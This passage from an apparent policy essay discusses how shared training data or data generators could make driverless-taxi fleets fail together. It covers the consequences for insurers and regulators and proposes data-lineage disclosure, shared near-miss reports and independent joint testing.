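### When a bad year matters

Correlation matters when failures that happen together do more harm than they would separately. Ten accidents in one year are no worse than one accident a year for ten years if each does the same harm and nobody could have prevented the later ones.

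This can happen when a new trigger reaches every fleet at once. Suppose shops across a country start selling a folding scooter that people ride lying down, and the generator's training data contains no examples of it. All ten fleets may start misjudging riders in the same month, before any company has had time to learn from another's accident.

Independence also matters when machines of different makes rely on each other. In a warehouse, a robot from one company and a forklift from another might each have a 1 percent chance of missing a crouching worker, and the site's safety plan might depend on at least one of them stopping. Both would miss the worker once in 10,000 times if they failed independently, but once in 100 times if they shared the blind spot completely. Here correlation raises the average harm as well as the chance of a bad year, because somebody gets hurt only when both machines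 fail.

Withdrawing many fleets at once over a shared fault can cause harm even if the fault has hurt nobody. If ten companies each provide a tenth of a city's night taxis and one stops, the other nine can take on many of its passengers. If all ten stop, none is left to carry them. A regulator who foresees this might hesitate to take the fleets off the road, so the fault could remain in use longer than it would if only one small fleet had it.

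Insurers have to plan for losses in the worst year as well as the average year. Suppose one insurer covers all ten fleets and pays $20 million for each fleet with the blind spot. Its expected cost is $10 million whether the fleets are independent or all depend on the same generator. But to have at least a 99 percent chance of covering the claims, it needs $60 million if they are independent and $200 million if they share a generator. Holding the extra money is expensive, so premiums would probably rise even though the expected number of accidents stayed the same.

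Regulators can miss a shared flaw when they use one company's record to judge another's. According to Betschinske and colleagues, one of the ways to set an acceptable level of risk in ISO 21448 is to require a new system to be at least as good as comparable established ones. If the established systems all miss people under umbrellas, a new system that also misses them would look normal.

Shared causes can also make another company's record more informative. In the middle column of the table, if one fleet has the blind spot, each of the others has a 50 percent chance of having it too, compared with 5 percent if they were independent. A regulator who finds the fault in Alder's taxis would therefore have good reason to test Birch's. Clean records from other fleets are reassuring only if those fleets have encountered the situation, so a fleet that has never driven on a wet night provides no evidence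 about how it handles umbrellas there.

Correlation between companies matters much less if their failures happen at different times, harm different people and don't overwhelm the people who have to respond. It also makes little difference to a single passenger, whose risk depends on the taxi they are in. In a city where one company runs nearly all the driverless taxis, most of the correlation already exists because the taxis run the same software.

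A better generator can still be worth sharing, as in the three-developer example, particularly if the fleets can stop safely and other transport is available.

### What insurers and regulators have said

Li and colleagues, who work for the reinsurer Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, call the problem aggregated risk. They give the example of hospitals whose dosing models learn from similar public datasets, so that several hospitals prescribe wrong doses at the same time. They see self-driving cars as a similar case, because different companies train on similar data. They expect errors to become more correlated as companies rely more on foundation models and public datasets, and they call for ways to reduce the risk.

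This research paper by insurers' employees gives no premiums, coverage limits or reserve estimates for insuring fleets. Its image experiments used only 2,000 training images and 500 test images per dataset, and the researchers did not try to maximize the models' accuracy. An insurer could not use the measured correlations to decide what to charge a robotaxi company.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, raised a similar concern in November 2024. It warned that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make banks' and investors' trading, lending and pricing more correlated. Correlated trading can directly cause harm because many firms selling at once push prices down for all of them. Failures in separate cars don't worsen one another in this way unless the cars depend on one another or have to stop at the same time.

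NHTSA's letter about emergency scenes shows that a road safety regulator can treat similar failures as an industry-wide problem. But the letter addressed how the vehicles behaved and did not attribute the pattern to shared training data.

### Disclosure, shared reports and joint tests

Developers could disclose which models and datasets went into their training data. If they gave a regulator the breakdown by scene type suggested earlier, the regulator could warn the affected companies as soon as someone found a fault.

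Naming each generator's vendor would not be enough to show independence, because different vendors' generators can share parts such as the video encoder. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, addresses a similar problem by treating each kind of dependency separately.

Record-keeping should cost less for companies that follow ISO/PAS 8800, because they already have to link their data to safety requirements. But a carmaker may not know what its suppliers used. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists poor documentation of data shared between organizations as a source of risk, partly because recipients may misunderstand the data's limitations. A disclosure rule would therefore have to cover suppliers too.

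Companies could reasonably object that lineage records reveal trade secrets, and that attackers could use a public list to choose which generator to tamper with. Confidential disclosure to a regulator would address much of this. Less obviously, insurers might charge more for using a popular generator and push developers toward a worse one. The insurer would lose less in its worst year, but more people might be hurt on average. Lineage records also don't show which companies have already corrected a blind spot.

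Shared incident reports provide evidence of actual failures. Recall reports already provide some, but they arrive after a company has recognized a defect. Reports of near misses would come sooner and could show a pattern before anyone was hurt. To be useful, they would have to describe the scene in enough detail for another developer to test it, and a phrase like "failed to yield to pedestrian" is too vague for that.

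The main objection is that companies would be giving lawyers and competitors a list of their mistakes. A regulator could remove names before sharing reports and protect companies that report promptly from some penalties, but it would then have less power to punish carelessness.

Sharing the recordings themselves is difficult. Betschinske and colleagues explain that differences in a sensor's resolution or mounting position can change what a system detects, so a developer cannot simply replay another company's recording through its own software. They found no published method for checking whether recordings adapted to different sensors can validly replace new test drives. A developer might use a world foundation model to redraw the scene from its own camera's position, but the model could remove or distort whatever caused the accident.

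An independent tester would run every company's system on the same real scenes and count how often they failed together. This joint test would not rely on lineage records or accident reports. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a coincident-failure ratio, which is 1 if failures are independent, for a set of test cases with known flaws. As with the earlier ratios, the tester should publish the joint failure rate alongside it.

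Labeling the 10,000-pedestrian test suggested earlier would be affordable. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that a person needs 5 to 90 minutes to label a picture, which would cost about €0.78 to €22.50 at German wages from 2019. With one picture per pedestrian, labeling would therefore cost between about €8,000 and €225,000. Filming would add to the cost, particularly if each company needed recordings from its own sensors.

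Testers could get around the sensor problem by bringing all the cars to the same test track and having actors cross in front of them, or dummies where a failure to detect the person would be dangerous. Betschinske and colleagues note that testers can repeat rare events on tracks, but that tracks are expensive to use and much simpler than real streets. A track test could show whether ten systems detect a person under an umbrella, but perhaps not whether they detect one in front of a crowded bus stop.

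Testers would have to keep the scenes secret and replace them regularly, or developers would train for the test. Developers should also keep running their own tests, because a shared test can leave the same faults in every product, as in Popov and Littlewood's model.

The choice of scenes should also be independent of the developers. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three pieces of software. An AI verifier that started without seeing the builder's work found more of them than the builder's own tests did, but using a verifier from a different provider didn't improve the results further. The study did not involve cars, but it suggests that testers, whoever they are, should choose scenes before seeing the developers' lists.

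No affordable joint test could prove that two systems are independent enough to justify multiplying their failure rates, for the reason Gottschalk and colleagues give. But such a test could find large blind spots shared by products already on the road, so it is a good first step. A regulator could start by testing the systems on a few dozen kinds of scene, request lineage records only from companies whose systems fail together, and then have those companies retrain without the suspected clips to see whether the failures disappear.
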